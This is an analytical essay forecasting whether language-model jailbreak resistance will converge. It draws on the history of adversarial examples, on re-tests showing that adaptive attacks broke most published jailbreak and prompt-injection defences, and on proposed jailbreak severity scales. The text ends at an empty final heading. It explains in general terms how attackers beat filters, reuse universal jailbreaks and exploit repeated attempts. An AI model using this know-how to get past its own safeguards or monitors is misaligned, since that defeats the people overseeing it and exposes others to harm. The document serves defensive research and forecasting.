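# Forecasting jailbreak resistance from the history of adversarial machine learning

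## What would it mean for jailbreak resistance to converge?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer has trained or built it to refuse. Companies that offer chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do not want them to write ransomware or help someone grow a pathogen. Their safeguards include training the models to decline such requests, filters that scan questions and answers, monitors that search past conversations, and checks on who holds an account. People keep finding inputs that get past these safeguards, even as developers fix earlier weaknesses.

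Researchers first found the underlying problem in image recognition. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such images in 2013, and the best image classifiers were still vulnerable nearly ten years later, according to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. One attack in the essay requires no programming. If someone sticks a paper label naming another object on an apple, CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with words, may identify the apple as that object.

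A jailbreak can be just as harmless. Suppose a shop tells its support chatbot to keep its system prompt, the standing instructions it runs on, private, and a customer talks the chatbot into reciting it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes its own models' system prompts and does not try to stop the models from disclosing them.

The contests between attackers and defenders in image recognition, spam filtering and antivirus software offer three histories for judging whether jailbreak resistance will converge. Convergence here means that extra effort no longer helps attackers much, and that this remains true as new models replace old ones. The models must also stay useful, since a model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak. Developers can gain some resistance through over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls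 a safety margin, a band of probably innocent cybersecurity requests that its filters block as a precaution. Part of any measured gain may come from such a margin, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index for models, scores refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones.

### What the attacker knows and can afford

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they have.

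Attackers differ in how much they know about a model. An attacker who has its internals, meaning its numerical parameters and code, can calculate which changes to an input will push the output furthest in the wanted direction. An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to search by trial and error. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls the first kind of access white-box and the second gray-box. It reserves "black box" for an attacker with no more than a general idea of the system, though many other writers use that term for anyone who sees only answers. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give everyone white-box access. Their users can also remove the refusals directly instead of searching for a jailbreak. The question of convergence therefore applies mainly to models that a company runs on its own servers.

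The attacker may also know how the defence works. An attack designed with that knowledge is called adaptive, and it is the fairest test of whether a defence will last. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe a version of this test for Google DeepMind. Their red team, which plays the attacker, may receive full details of the safeguards or face filters that the developer has deliberately loosened. This compensates for the chance that a real attacker will work much harder than the testers did. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, tries common techniques, so its results are informative about casual misuse but of little use for predicting what a determined expert could do.

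The number of tries matters as much as knowledge. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists each model's chance of a break within one attempt. For jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons, its November 2026 results give 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt were independent, with a chance *p* of success, an attacker with *n* attempts would get through at least once with probability

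1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have roughly even odds of at least one success after twelve attempts against Gemini 4 Neon and after fifty against GPT-6.2 Astra. After a hundred attempts, the chances would be above 99% and about 76%. Real attempts are not independent. Some requests fail every time, which helps the defender, while a clever attacker learns from each refusal. The provider may also ban an account that sends fifty suspicious messages. Still, the arithmetic shows why small percentages can be misleading, since an attacker facing a success rate four times lower needs only about four times as many attempts to reach the same odds.

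Convergence also depends on what counts as a successful jailbreak. One harmful answer may be of little use to someone whose project needs many. If a project needs ten separate answers, with one try at each, a technique that works on half of all questions will get the full set about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰), while one that works on 95% will get it about 60% of the time. Developers therefore worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

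These considerations favour measuring resistance by the money or expert time needed to jailbreak a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The money or time needed can keep rising after attack success rates have stopped being informative, as they do when testers eventually break nearly every model they try. However, Shah and colleagues write that although red teams can already quantify how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

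### Four end states

The contest could come to rest in four places.

1. **Proof.** A mathematical argument shows that no attack in a realistic class works. Everything hangs on "realistic": a proof that covers swapping a few characters leaves the attacker free to rewrite the whole sentence.
2. **Failure within a budget.** Nobody has a proof, but the best attackers, using adaptive attacks, fail within a large fixed budget. Testers have to name the budget beforehand. Otherwise any new defence qualifies until the day someone bothers to attack it.
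3. **Rarity through cost.** Attacks still work, but they cost so much that misuse is rare.
4. **No lasting gain.** Defenders may be ahead for a few weeks or months, after which attackers are back to getting what they want at about the old price.

States 1 to 3 all count as convergence, but they differ greatly in strength. Ordinary software, which people use for banking every day, is perhaps the most familiar example of state 3. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* observes that most major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would let a remote attacker take full control, but that most attackers are unable to find one.

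State 4 is harder to recognise because it is a trend, and a single test only measures resistance at one moment. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98–100% of cases, in every domain tested. More tellingly, a public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked on it unchanged. State 4 would look like this if it held across the industry, but one developer's neglect is weak evidence about what a developer who tries hard can achieve. A good month for defenders doesn't establish state 3 either. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes a balance that has swung between a stark advantage for defenders and one for attackers.

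A single model can be in two states at once, for different kinds of request. Suppose a developer has built special filters for questions about pathogens. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons takes a team of specialists two months and costs $200,000, which perhaps two in a thousand people who might want such help can raise. The same model also refuses to write insulting verses about a user's colleagues, but anyone can get round that refusal in ten minutes. Tricks circulate on a forum, and each time the developer blocks one, another appears within a week. This model is in state 3 for biological weapons and state 4 for insults, and an average of the two would not describe its resistance to either.

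State 3 also has a weakness that the other forms of convergence lack. It deters only attackers who think success isn't worth the time and money required, so it may not deter a government weapons programme with a large budget. And if the two-month team publishes its recipe, others can use it with almost no effort. State 3 lasts only while working jailbreaks stay scarce, or while developers can patch them faster than they spread.

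*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* would consider the problem solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes, which it describes as a low bar. This definition allows bounded losses. Attackers might permanently trick AI systems into handing over 10% more in a trade, or temporarily divert most of a system's resources, provided no lasting damage follows and the attackers eventually run out of tricks. States 1 and 2 could meet that bar for the attacks and budgets they cover, and so could a strong version of state 3.

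In March 2023 the essay gave a 20% chance that this would happen before transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale), a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards and a 35% chance that it never would. More than two-thirds of the 65% chance of an eventual solution therefore falls after the arrival of the systems for which it would matter most. These estimates are subjective and cover a wider problem than jailbreaks, including AI systems that exploit one another, but they are still a useful early marker.

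### Weighing jailbreaks by severity

In the imaginary model above, two people in a thousand had the resources for the biological jailbreak. Two successes would be a very good result if the jailbreak only produced insults, but even two may be too many if it helped build a weapon that might kill many thousands. What counts as "rare" in state 3 therefore depends on the harm, which can't be seen from a bare count of jailbreaks or an average success rate over a mixed list of requests.

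For two decades, software security has used CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, to score each flaw from 0 to 10 so that organisations know what to repair first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a similar rating for jailbreaks. Its three criteria are how much capability the attacker gains, how wide the jailbreak's scope is, and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

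A draft that Anthropic published in the summer of 2026, for cybersecurity only, shows how such a scale can work in detail. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step up is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores add up to the level:

- *Capability gain* measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already to hand. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts. Output that an expert must sort through to find the few usable parts scores lower, because the attacker still has to supply the missing judgment.
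- *Breadth* measures how many distinct tasks the same technique unlocks. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero.
- *Ease of weaponization* measures the effort and skill needed to get from the recipe to a working attack.
- *Discoverability* measures how easily an attacker can get hold of the recipe. A public technique gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

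If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, the sum sets a minimum rating, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough by itself, because no fix will be available soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other known weaknesses.

The draft's most instructive case is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell then, assuming no other tool could, would rate as serious. The same jailbreak, with the same model behaviour, would rate zero today because the rating is relative to what other tools can do, and every security scanner now detects the flaw.

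Harm from jailbreaks can fall without any improvement in safeguards, once the same help is freely available elsewhere. It can also grow while attack success rates stay the same, because a more capable model can help an attacker more when its safeguards fail. The cost to jailbreak doesn't reflect either change, so a forecast should treat cost and severity separately.

Severity ratings also depend on who makes them. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, in *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, traces Anthropic's proposal to the announcement of 30 June 2026 that Fable 5 was returning after a brief suspension over export controls, so the company had a strong interest in how seriously governments took a given jailbreak. Outside testers have complained about developers' role in these judgments. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, reports from experience in the co-written article *AI Jailbreak Disclosure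 Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that laboratories listen to reports but dispute their severity and set their own timetables for repairs. CNAS proposes a standing process under two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models across the industry and then assess the risk. An arrangement like this would make severity figures from different companies comparable, which forecasters badly need.

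### Forecasting from past cases

An editor can predict when a manuscript will arrive by studying the author's plan or by looking at when past manuscripts arrived. Suppose fifteen of the last twenty came in more than six months late. Those twenty manuscripts are a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and 75% is the base rate, the frequency of the outcome among them. Reference-class forecasting starts from the base rate and adjusts for known differences in the current case. Its main advantage is that the base rate includes projects that went wrong for reasons nobody had put in the plan.

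The weak point of reference class forecasting is the choice of class. For jailbreaks, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* alone can support quite different forecasts. It divides defences for machine learning models into those that attackers have broken and those that nobody has yet seriously tried to break, and a forecaster who uses these defences as the reference class will lean heavily toward state 4. A few lines later, it notes that software security has improved markedly over time, which points to state 3. Researchers disagree about which of the older histories language models most resemble.

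The forecast also depends on what is counted as a case. Counting every published defence gives a large class, but its members are far from independent, since many share the same idea and fall to the same attack. If whole contests are counted instead, there are three cases: image classifiers, spam filters and malware detectors. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, estimates the chance of success in the next case as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of past successes and *n* the number of cases. With three contests, the rule gives 20% if none of them converged, 40% if one did, 60% if two did and 80% if all three did, so reclassifying a single contest moves the forecast by twenty percentage points.

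So a forecast has to depend heavily on the details of each history, such as whether attackers could test their inputs against the real defence before using them and whether defenders could send a fix to everyone at once. The most important detail is how much harm one failure did. A spam filter that lets through one bad message in a thousand is good, but a safeguard against biological weapons with the same failure rate might not be good enough.

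## How far did image classifiers get in a decade?

In 2013 a neural network recognised a photograph as a school bus with 94% confidence. After Szegedy and colleagues added a pattern too faint to notice, the network labelled the photograph an ostrich with 97% confidence. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio, 2025) uses this example to mark the start of the field's boom. Researchers have since written thousands of papers on the problem, and many used the same small test, so we can plot their progress over time.

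### The standard test

The test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes, such as cats, horses, ships and trucks. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The attacker may change each value by at most 8, a limit written as 8/255 in papers. This is about 3% of the full range, and a person usually sees the same picture with a little grain.

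Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. A 32 × 32 image has 3,072 colour values, three for each pixel. A simple classifier might multiply each value by a weight and add up the results, with weights that are all the same size but some positive and some negative. Random noise mostly cancels out, so its typical effect on the total grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 55 here. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can make every change push the total the same way. The effect then grows with the number of values itself, and is about 55 times as large as that of random noise of the same strength. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they behave enough like the simple classifier to share its weakness.

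Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack. The RobustBench leaderboard has tracked it since 2020. An ordinary network on the leaderboard gets 94.8% of unaltered images right and 0.0% of attacked ones.

A robustness score also depends on the quality of the attack. In the early years each team chose the attacks for its own defence, and the results tended to make the defence look stronger than it was. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. Three of them use the network's internals and the fourth uses only its outputs. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to this variety, its fixed settings and its automatic checks that an attack has run to completion. When researchers applied it to published defences,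 almost all scored lower than first reported, according to the abstract of *RobustBench*. One 2020 model's score fell from a reported 58% to 53.4%.

The attack also takes little compute. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, demonstrates a reduced version that uses two of the four attacks. This version took 17 seconds to process 50 images and cut one defended network's accuracy on them from 92% to 52%. A simpler attack had left it at 58%.

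AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, because a defence may block its four attacks but not others. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude some kinds of defence, including those that add randomness, and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. For example, MeanSparse, an add-on for networks that are already robust, scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would be the record. An attack adapted to it lowered the score to 73.1%, slightly below the 73.7% of the network MeanSparse was meant to improve.

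### Adversarial training

Almost every high score on the leaderboard comes from adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017, as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change to the image. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 means that no colour value changes by more than 8/255. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer f gets worse. The inner part finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer part finds the weights that work best against those changes.

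*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure for adversarial training. In each training step, the program first makes a small random change to every image in a batch. It then works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, and moves the value by 2 in that direction. If a value is now more than 8 from the original, the program moves it back to that limit. After ten rounds of these adjustments, it updates the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The next batch needs new attacks because the network has changed. A training step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

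The method has no guarantee, since ten small moves may miss the most damaging change, but it has lasted well in practice. The network Madry and colleagues trained in 2017 still scores 44.0% under AutoAttack, an attack that did not exist at the time.

### The record from 2017 to 2024

The table gives the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each year with a new record. The figures come from RobustBench, which lists the lower accuracy wherever an adapted attack has beaten AutoAttack.

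| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% | Adversarial training |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% | Extra unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% | Extra photographs, much larger network |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% | Extra photographs, better data augmentation |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 50 million synthetic images, revised network design |
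| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 300 million synthetic images, larger network |

In 2017, the attack made the best network misclassify about half of the images it classified correctly when they were unaltered. By 2024, the share for the best network had fallen to about a fifth.

Most of that improvement came early. Robust accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points a year between 2017 and 2020, and by 2.0 points a year between 2020 and 2024. Some slowing is inevitable as a score approaches its maximum, so the error rate is a fairer measure. It fell by about 15% a year in the first period and 6% a year in the second. Progress had slowed but not stopped, with robust accuracy still rising by an average of 2.4 points a year from 2021 to 2024.

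Progress since then is harder to judge. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Teams have to submit their models, so the gap may reflect a loss of interest as much as a lack of progress. Research continues, though. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, proposes another add-on for adversarially trained networks and still treats AutoAttack as the most reliable test.

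A perfect score is probably out of reach, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images levels off at around 90%. The attack had made the original label wrong in about one case in ten. Meaningless specks can be enough to fool a fragile network, but an attack on a robust one has to change what the picture appears to show, for example by making a horse look less like a horse. The study was small. If its estimate is right, the 2024 record was about 16 points short of human performance, and changes within the 8/255 limit can be enough to alter what a picture shows.

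Progress was less uniform on harder image datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy was 36.9% in 2020 and 42.7% in 2023. ImageNet has a thousand classes and much larger images, and the usual limit on the attacker's changes to an image is half as large. The record there rose from 38.1% in 2020 to 59.7% at the end of 2023, mostly through large networks with newer designs. The slowdown after 2020 was therefore partly specific to CIFAR-10, where researchers had already made the easier gains.

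### Data, size and new ideas

The leaderboard has enough entries for a rough estimate of how much each source of progress contributed. Comparing entries that use the same network and data isolates the effect of better training methods. Many teams have trained a network called WideResNet-34-10 on only the original CIFAR-10 training images. Their best scores were 44.0% in 2017, 53.1% in 2019, 56.2% in 2020 and 58.0% in 2022. Two entries from 2024 reached 57.3% and 57.1%. Better training methods therefore account for about 14 of the 30 points gained overall, and about 12 of those 14 came between 2017 and 2020.

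Extra training data accounted for much of the remaining improvement. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained the same large network with and without additional photographs, and its robust accuracy was 65.9% with them and 57.1% without. No training idea since 2019 has raised robust accuracy as much in a single step. A year later, the same group replaced the photographs with 100 million images from a generative model and reached 66.1% with the same kind of network. In 2023, another team reached 70.7% with that network design and half as many synthetic images, because a newer generator produced better ones.

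Larger networks scored higher in the group's work with the 100 million synthetic images. A small network reached 58.5%, a medium one 63.4% and a large one 66.1%. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues gained about two points by moving from a large network to a larger one.

The gains from these contributions can't simply be added together, because a bigger network makes better use of more data. But since about 2020, progress has come mainly from scale. The 2024 record used 6,000 synthetic images for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Scaling laws can be used to estimate how much more progress additional computing power could bring.

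### Why is the problem so hard?

Researchers have offered three main explanations, and each leads to a different expectation about further progress.

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can erase or reverse. In their best-known experiment, they slightly altered ordinary images so that a standard network misclassified them, then labelled each image with the network's wrong answer. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". Almost every label in the resulting training set looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on this set recognised cats in unaltered photographs far better than chance. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

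If this is right, ordinary training will not remove the weakness, however accurate the network becomes, because it rewards the network for using every pattern that works. The standard network's 0.0% score is consistent with this. The account also explains why an attack on one network often works on another, since both have learned the same patterns from similar data. Progress then requires a training method that does not reward the use of brittle patterns, and the network may lose some clean accuracy without them.

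In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues argued for a more hopeful explanation, that robust learning needs more data. In their simplified mathematical model, each class is a cloud of points in *d* dimensions. A single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, while a robust one needs roughly √*d* examples. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, that would mean about 55 times as many. This figure shouldn't be applied to real photographs, but the prediction that more data improves robustness has held up very well, as Gowal and colleagues' comparison shows. But a 6,000-fold increase in data has still left a quarter of attacked images misclassified. Synthetic images may be poor substitutes for real ones, or a lack of data may be only part of the problem.

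The third explanation is the least encouraging. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case in which accuracy and robustness conflict however much data there is. One feature of each input is hard to alter and points to the right label with probability *p*. Many other features are each only weakly informative, and together they are almost perfect, but a small change can turn them all against the classifier. If a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is *e*, then its robust accuracy can be at most

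*e* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

For *p* = 95%, a classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs can have at most 19% robust accuracy. At 99.9% clean accuracy, the maximum is 1.9%. A classifier that uses only the sturdy feature is 95% accurate on both clean and perturbed inputs.

The leaderboard partly supports this account. With WideResNet-34-10 and no extra data, clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.1% to 85.3%, while robust accuracy rose by 14 points. With extra data, both scores rose, as the table shows, and one 2024 entry that mixes a robust network with an ordinary one reached 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy. Any strict trade-off on CIFAR-10 must therefore lie beyond the levels reached so far.

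But robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with standard networks of the same or a closely related design. On CIFAR-10, at the 8/255 limit, the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate, and on CIFAR-100 the gap was 17.5 points. Papers rarely report this gap because they compare robust models with one another. The corresponding problem in language models is over-refusal. Researchers are still trying to narrow the gap in image classifiers. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its method with nine others from the previous five years that address the same trade-off.

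The three accounts are compatible, and the truth is probably a mixture. They differ most on what happens if researchers keep adding good data. Schmidt's argument implies that robust accuracy should keep rising without a loss in clean accuracy, while Tsipras and colleagues' argument implies that eventually one can rise only if the other falls. Results up to 2024 look more like what Schmidt's argument implies, but with sharply diminishing returns.

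### Does anyone attack real classifiers this way?

Researchers have shown that attacks can work in the physical world. Biggio lists printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and altered road signs, but these were academic demonstrations. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a website's filter may find it easier to crop it or try another picture than to calculate 3,072 tiny changes.

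Kevin Eykholt, who led the work on road signs, now argues with Ahmed and colleagues in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that most published attacks would be hard to carry out against a working system. Their main example is an attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, needs the detection model's internals and, even in the version with partial knowledge, an accurate picture of tens of thousands of access requests a week. A physician who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 of these. Anyone able to get the rest would probably work in the IT department and could bypass the detector altogether.

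The same complaint applies to the CIFAR-10 test. The attacker gets the network's weights and as many tries as the attack needs, and the defender has no chance to notice. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the weights secret, look for suspicious series of queries and close accounts. Eykholt and colleagues found that the probing phase of existing attacks stands out from normal use, so simple detection can stop some of them before they begin. In these respects, the record of image classifiers is too pessimistic a guide to language models protected in these ways.

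If few criminals attack image classifiers this way, few companies lose money from the weakness, so companies also have little reason to spend heavily on fixing it. Even the compute-heavy classifier that set the 2024 record took only somewhat more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, while the small language model Llama 7B took about 4 × 10²² by the method Bartoldson and colleagues use. A developer whose product might help someone build a weapon has far more reason to spend money on a fix.

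In other respects the test is too easy for the defender. It has only ten possible answers and strictly limits what the attacker may change. No such limit applies to the paper label on the apple or to someone rewriting a request to a chatbot. Robustness within the limit doesn't reliably extend beyond it. When Croce and colleagues tested three adversarially trained networks on images with simulated heavy fog, the networks scored between 22% and 39%, compared with 74% for an ordinary network. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but the fog result shows that it can protect against some kinds and not others.

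I would give the record considerable weight in judging whether training alone can make a model withstand an attacker who knows everything about it.

After seven years of work, image classifiers on CIFAR-10 withstood AutoAttack, an automated attack that takes little effort to run, about three times in four. The gains were real and lasting, but they fell well short of convergence. The record shows little about how much effort a successful attack takes, because AutoAttack runs with fixed settings and counts only successes and failures. A defence that raised the time an attacker needs from one minute to a day would get the same perfect score as one that raised it to two months.

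## How often do published defences survive attackers who know them?

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every network. An attacker who has read a defence's paper and code can often do better by targeting that defence's weak point. Since 2017, researchers have attacked batches of published defences this way, and the share that survived gives a base rate for new ones.

### Forty-four defences

The first batch of defences were detectors. Attempts to make networks classify altered images correctly had mostly failed, so some researchers tried to detect and reject such images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the idea. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the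 attacker didn't know about it, but none when the attacker did. Evading it required changes to the pictures that were only about 10% larger.

A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access, except for two that came with a mathematical proof. Their attacks broke six of the nine completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, were only as robust as their papers claimed. The less robust of them misclassified 85% of the attacked images, even with the attacker limited to changes half as large as in the standard test.

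Defenders responded to the criticism by testing against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen of the newer defences, chosen from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and reported all the results. All thirteen defences failed, and with most of them the network did no better than an undefended one. The attacks needed no new techniques. The team sent its results to the groups that had developed the defences. All but one replied, and all that replied agreed that the attacks worked.

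The fourth batch consists of defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve, chosen to cover four techniques: extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate filters, and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and 71% of the time against the most resistant, a filter called PIGuard.

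Only two of these twelve defences faced jailbreaks. The other ten faced prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email. The two problems are closely related, and the jailbreak defences did no better than the rest. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against one and 100% of the time against the other.

| Study | Selection | Tested | Held |
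|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | First seven papers on detection | 10 | 0 |
| Athalye and colleagues | All defences without proofs at one conference that claimed to resist full access | 9 | 2 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Distinct ideas from three conferences | 13 | 0 |
| Nasr and colleagues | Four kinds of technique for language models | 12 | 0 |

### What is the survival rate?

Two of 44 defences held. By the rule of succession, the estimated chance that the next one holds is (2 + 1)/(44 + 2), or 6.5%. If the 44 cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. They are not fully independent, since many of the defences share a flaw and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four studies. The estimate is for survival against some of the best attackers in the field.

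Borderline cases make little difference to the estimate. Counting the partly broken defence as a survivor raises it to 8.7%. Including two further re-tests, which cover seventeen defences, would lower the estimate to 4.8%, ignoring any overlap. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine image defences that clean up each input or adjust the network while it is in use, and found none significantly better than ordinary adversarial training. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which attacks got past all eight prompt injection defences tested.

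How the studies selected defences matters more. Experts who can choose their targets have good reason to pick ones that look breakable, and those who break nothing may have nothing to publish. The first two studies left the least room for this bias because they covered nearly every defence in a defined group. Two of their 19 defences survived, which gives an estimate of 14%. None of the 25 in the two later studies did, which gives 3.7%. The difference rests on two survivors, so it may be chance, but the pooled figure of 6.5% may also be too low for another reason. A rule of one defence per idea leaves out most versions of adversarial training, the only idea in these studies that held up. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report dozens of these versions in *AutoAdvExBench*. For an academic defence picked at random, 14% is probably a better starting point than 6.5%.

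Commercial safeguards should do better than academic prototypes because they benefit from secrecy and monitoring, and because a company can repair a weakness after the first successful attack, whereas a published defence stays the same while the attacker works on it. Secrecy alone doesn't seem to be enough. Model Armor, a proprietary Google filter, was one of the twelve language model defences, and the attacks on it succeeded more than 90% of the time. Combining several filters didn't stop Nasr and colleagues either. The base rate is therefore a fair guide to whether a single filter or training method will withstand a determined expert, but a poor one to how long a whole monitored service can hold out.

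The count of broken defences also doesn't show how hard each one was to break. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and deliberately did not study this, but a contest they ran gives some indication. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every defence they faced. But on the task used to test a defence called MELON, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. MELON counts as broken in the table, yet it made each attempt about 28 times less likely to work. The effect wasn't consistent, since with OpenAI's GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the success rate was slightly higher with MELON than without it. A filter called PromptGuard also coincided with more successes on five of six models. Still, a developer aiming for state 3, where attacks are possible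 but take a lot of effort, would care about a 28-fold difference that a count of broken defences leaves out.

A newer type of defence, which restricts what the model may do and doesn't depend on recognising malicious text, may have better prospects. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten prompt injection defences with an automated attacker that adapts to each. On one model, five of the ten had kept the success of standard attacks near zero, but the adapted attacks got through four of those five. The exception, Progent, is of the newer type. This approach suits prompt injection, where the harm is usually an action such as a payment. It would help less against a jailbreak that asks for dangerous instructions, because the harm is in the text the model writes. Progent was also tested with fewer attack resources than the twelve defences in the 2025 study.

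### Why do first evaluations look so good?

Most of the 44 defences worked in the experiments published with them. The simplest reason is that the defenders tested them on a fixed list of attacks. Such lists contain inputs that fooled earlier models, and a defence can learn to recognise those inputs without learning much about attacks in general. Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of the attacks on a standard list but 96% of the attacks designed against it.

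Tests of the PIGuard filter show how much a defence's measured success depends on the attacker. PIGuard blocked every attack on the standard list when it guarded an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. When Ma and colleagues used an attacker who had a small budget and could see only whether each attempt had worked, 28% of attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attacker the filter's confidence scores, and 71% succeeded. The set-ups differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

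Some defenders search for new attacks but use too little computing power, or use a general method without adapting it to their defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that even teams that tried to test adaptively often reused an attack designed to break an earlier defence.

Most attacks on image classifiers, including those used in adversarial training, depend on the gradient, a calculation of which small changes to an image would increase the network's error. A defence can make the gradient useless by adding randomness, or by making the network's output jump where it used to change smoothly. The attack then fails, although images that fool the network still exist. Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients, and seven of the nine defences they examined relied on it.

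An attacker who can see inside the network should do at least as well as one who can't. If the attacker without access does better, the other's search for changes that fool the network has failed. The search has also failed if an attack with no limit on its changes leaves some images correctly classified. With no limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, so the success rate should be 100%.

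The resulting errors can be large. Croce and colleagues re-tested one defence with a reported robust accuracy of 51.0% on CIFAR-10 and measured 3.7%. The defence also made the network 518 times slower. For another defence, with a reported robust accuracy of 79.2%, they measured 66.6%, the same as the underlying adversarially trained network scored without it.

### Why are language models harder to test?

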